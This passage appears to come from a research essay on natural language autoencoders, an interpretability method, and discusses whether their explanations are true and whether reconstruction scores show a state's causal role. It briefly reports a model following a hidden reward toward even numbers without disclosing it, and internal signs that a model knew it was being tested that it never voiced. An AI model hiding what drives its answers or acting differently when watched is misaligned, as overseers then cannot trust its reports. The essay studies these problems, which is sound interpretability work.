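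Because the warm start consists of Claude's guesses, a finished NLA might just repeat them. Zhang and Turner tested this in a 2026 study, cited by Lek and colleagues, by changing the guesses and keeping the rest of the training the same. They used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, with 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Their normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

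First they added a sentence to every description, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

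Next they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for instance by comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. These references were harder to remove, but only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, 0.6% after 200, and 2 in 1,000 at the end, one of which was about a Carthage College. Training is therefore good at removing irrelevant material.

For the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each text and write something related but entirely false. For a text advertising an Amsterdam workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude Opus 4.8 later split the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored how true each claim was of the text from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. Zhang and Turner call claims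 that pass this check plausible, because a claim can be true of the text without being true of the model's computation.

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended training with almost as high an FVE as the normal one, but its claims were plausible about a tenth as often, a difference that FVE alone would not show. Training made its claims slightly more accurate and the normal NLA's claims considerably less accurate.

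One likely reason is that Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. When the workshop advertisement broke off at "wheat", Claude made up a list of seven grains that was supposed to follow, but correctly said that the text ended in "wheat". Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that the released NLAs write three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has hardly any effect. When Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions for the warm start, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 rounds.

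On this reading, the reconstructor uses a few true words and ignores the inventions around them. It may instead have learned to decode the inventions. If Claude's falsehoods vary with the text in a regular way, a reconstructor can use them, just as it could undo the swap of cats and dogs. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A warm start in which Claude also misquoted the last word would help, because the FVE should then fall sharply if the first explanation is right.

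A later variant used no descriptions. The warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, but it did this badly, and the FVE was only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to 0.67, the same as for a normal NLA trained alongside it. The verbalizer's explanations were then invented passages that often resembled the original text. For a text about recipes that ended in "macaron", it wrote about a diet cookbook and also ended in "macaron". This was a quick experiment, and the researcher who ran it had little confidence in the details.

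All these results come from one small, fairly old model and a small set of training texts. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims far more often, even though its FVE was only 0.61. This is another reason not to judge explanations by FVE, and it also means that the 7.6% figure should not be applied to Claude. Nobody knows whether an NLA for a large model would recover from a false start.

### Identifying a state and describing its role

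An NLA that made no mistakes about the text might still be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot detect such a mistake. They imagine an explanation with two clauses: a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the state is the model deciding to soften bad news.

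The first clause identifies the state, and the second describes its role. If the first clause gives the reconstructor all it needs, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false role, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. A label can therefore score equally well whether it describes the role correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong.

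Their other example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In an earlier experiment on Haiku 3.5, researchers found a feature for Texas that was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model's internal state for Texas could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor recovers only Texas from each description, both get the same score, but only the first shows a reader how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The score doesn't measure the role Texas played in producing the answer, which the replacement experiment tested.

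The argument about what a high FVE can prove is convincing. The result of the experiment with false descriptions is close to what we would expect from it, although those descriptions were false about the text, not about a role. Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to descriptions of a role, since they accept elsewhere that such words can change the reconstruction. "The next line will end in rabbit" helps to identify an activation and also predicts what the model will do, so a wrong rhyme would probably lower the score. The distinction is clearer for motives, because whether a model apologises to soften bad news or to imitate polite writers may make little difference to the activation the reconstructor has to recover.

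The existing checks on single claims do not test whether a claim describes the model's later computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims to see how the reconstruction changed, but all the claims were about the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges separately whether each claim is true of the activation, but its definition of faithfulness leaves out later computation.

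### Do the edited explanations answer the objection?

The rabbit experiment seems to be a counterexample, because editing a sentence changed what the model wrote. But a vector made from text full of mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference at a single token. Although the edit contained no number that the vector could have promoted, the model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

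The setting is fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment could apparently not be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld reply that an edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. Whether that region plays the role the word suggests is a separate question, which the researchers answered by watching the model's output. This reply seems right. The edits are interventions, and they support the particular explanations that passed them, but they do not show that a good reconstruction alone would have been enough to support those explanations.

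Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the added vector may act much like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Overwriting h1 in the river network similarly left open what h1 represented. The rabbit edit is better evidence because the prediction was a particular new rhyme, not just some change, and it came true about half the time.

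### Testing what the explanations predict

If explanations described roles, they should help people predict what a model would do in a different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of unexpected behaviours. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short random-number program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" apparently caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

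An AI agent then read the original conversations and predicted whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate when it had access to NLA explanations or to labelled features from sparse autoencoders. The NLA explanations nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

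One would expect this if training rewards identifying an activation but not describing its role. Bazzani and Mossing suggest another explanation: a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, so even a perfect verbalizer could produce only a limited description of it. They also found that some of their auditing scores fell with longer training while reconstruction kept improving. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly reports that better reconstruction of activations does not necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behaviour.

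Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the two abilities on one released NLA, using its own reconstructor to score explanations. The right explanation ranked first against explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with a single claim made false, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 of these comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance.

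This shows again that an explanation can identify its activation while its details go unchecked. It is an imperfect test of truth, because Denamganaï had to treat the verbalizer's own explanation as true, and such explanations often already contain false claims. The altered claims were also about the conversation, and claims about roles should be even harder to check because there are no known answers to compare them with.

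Training can reduce the errors that are checkable against the text. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training rounds in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they had applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

### The conditions that Šekrst and Geld propose

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for claims about roles. The first, independence, requires changing the state and testing at least a sample of these claims against the model's resulting behaviour, using a check that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. The second, reference, requires developers to print the words that identify a state and the words that describe its role in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. The third concerns the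 stakes. An explanation that suggests where to look next needs less testing than one in a safety audit, but every user should know how often the NLA's checkable claims are false. Šekrst and Geld would treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check.

They also describe a way to carry out the test that takes little work, based on the rabbit experiment. A researcher edits only the clause about the role and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the two activations are the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher adds the difference to the target model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause predicts. For the state that supposedly softens bad news, a researcher could change "soften" to "state bluntly" and count the apologies in the model's output.

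If the reconstruction doesn't change, the clause could still be true, because the reconstructor's output may not depend on phrases of that kind. A successful edit would show what the added vector does, which may differ from what the original state was doing. The method would still improve on current practice, because it would put each claim about a role to a test that the claim could fail.

It would be most useful for claims that a model knows it is being tested. In a safety test about destructive actions in code, Anthropic found signs of this in the explanations 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Across several tests, the signs became more common when researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same changes would appear if the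 model's internal state only reflected artificial wording. They say no independent check is available in such cases, which are the ones the tool is meant for.

That seems too pessimistic about this case, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions. A researcher could keep a prompt's stilted wording and add convincing evidence that it came from a real customer. A state that registers wording should stay about the same, while a belief about being tested should weaken. Designing such a pair of prompts is harder for a hidden goal that nobody planted, because the researcher would first have to guess the goal.
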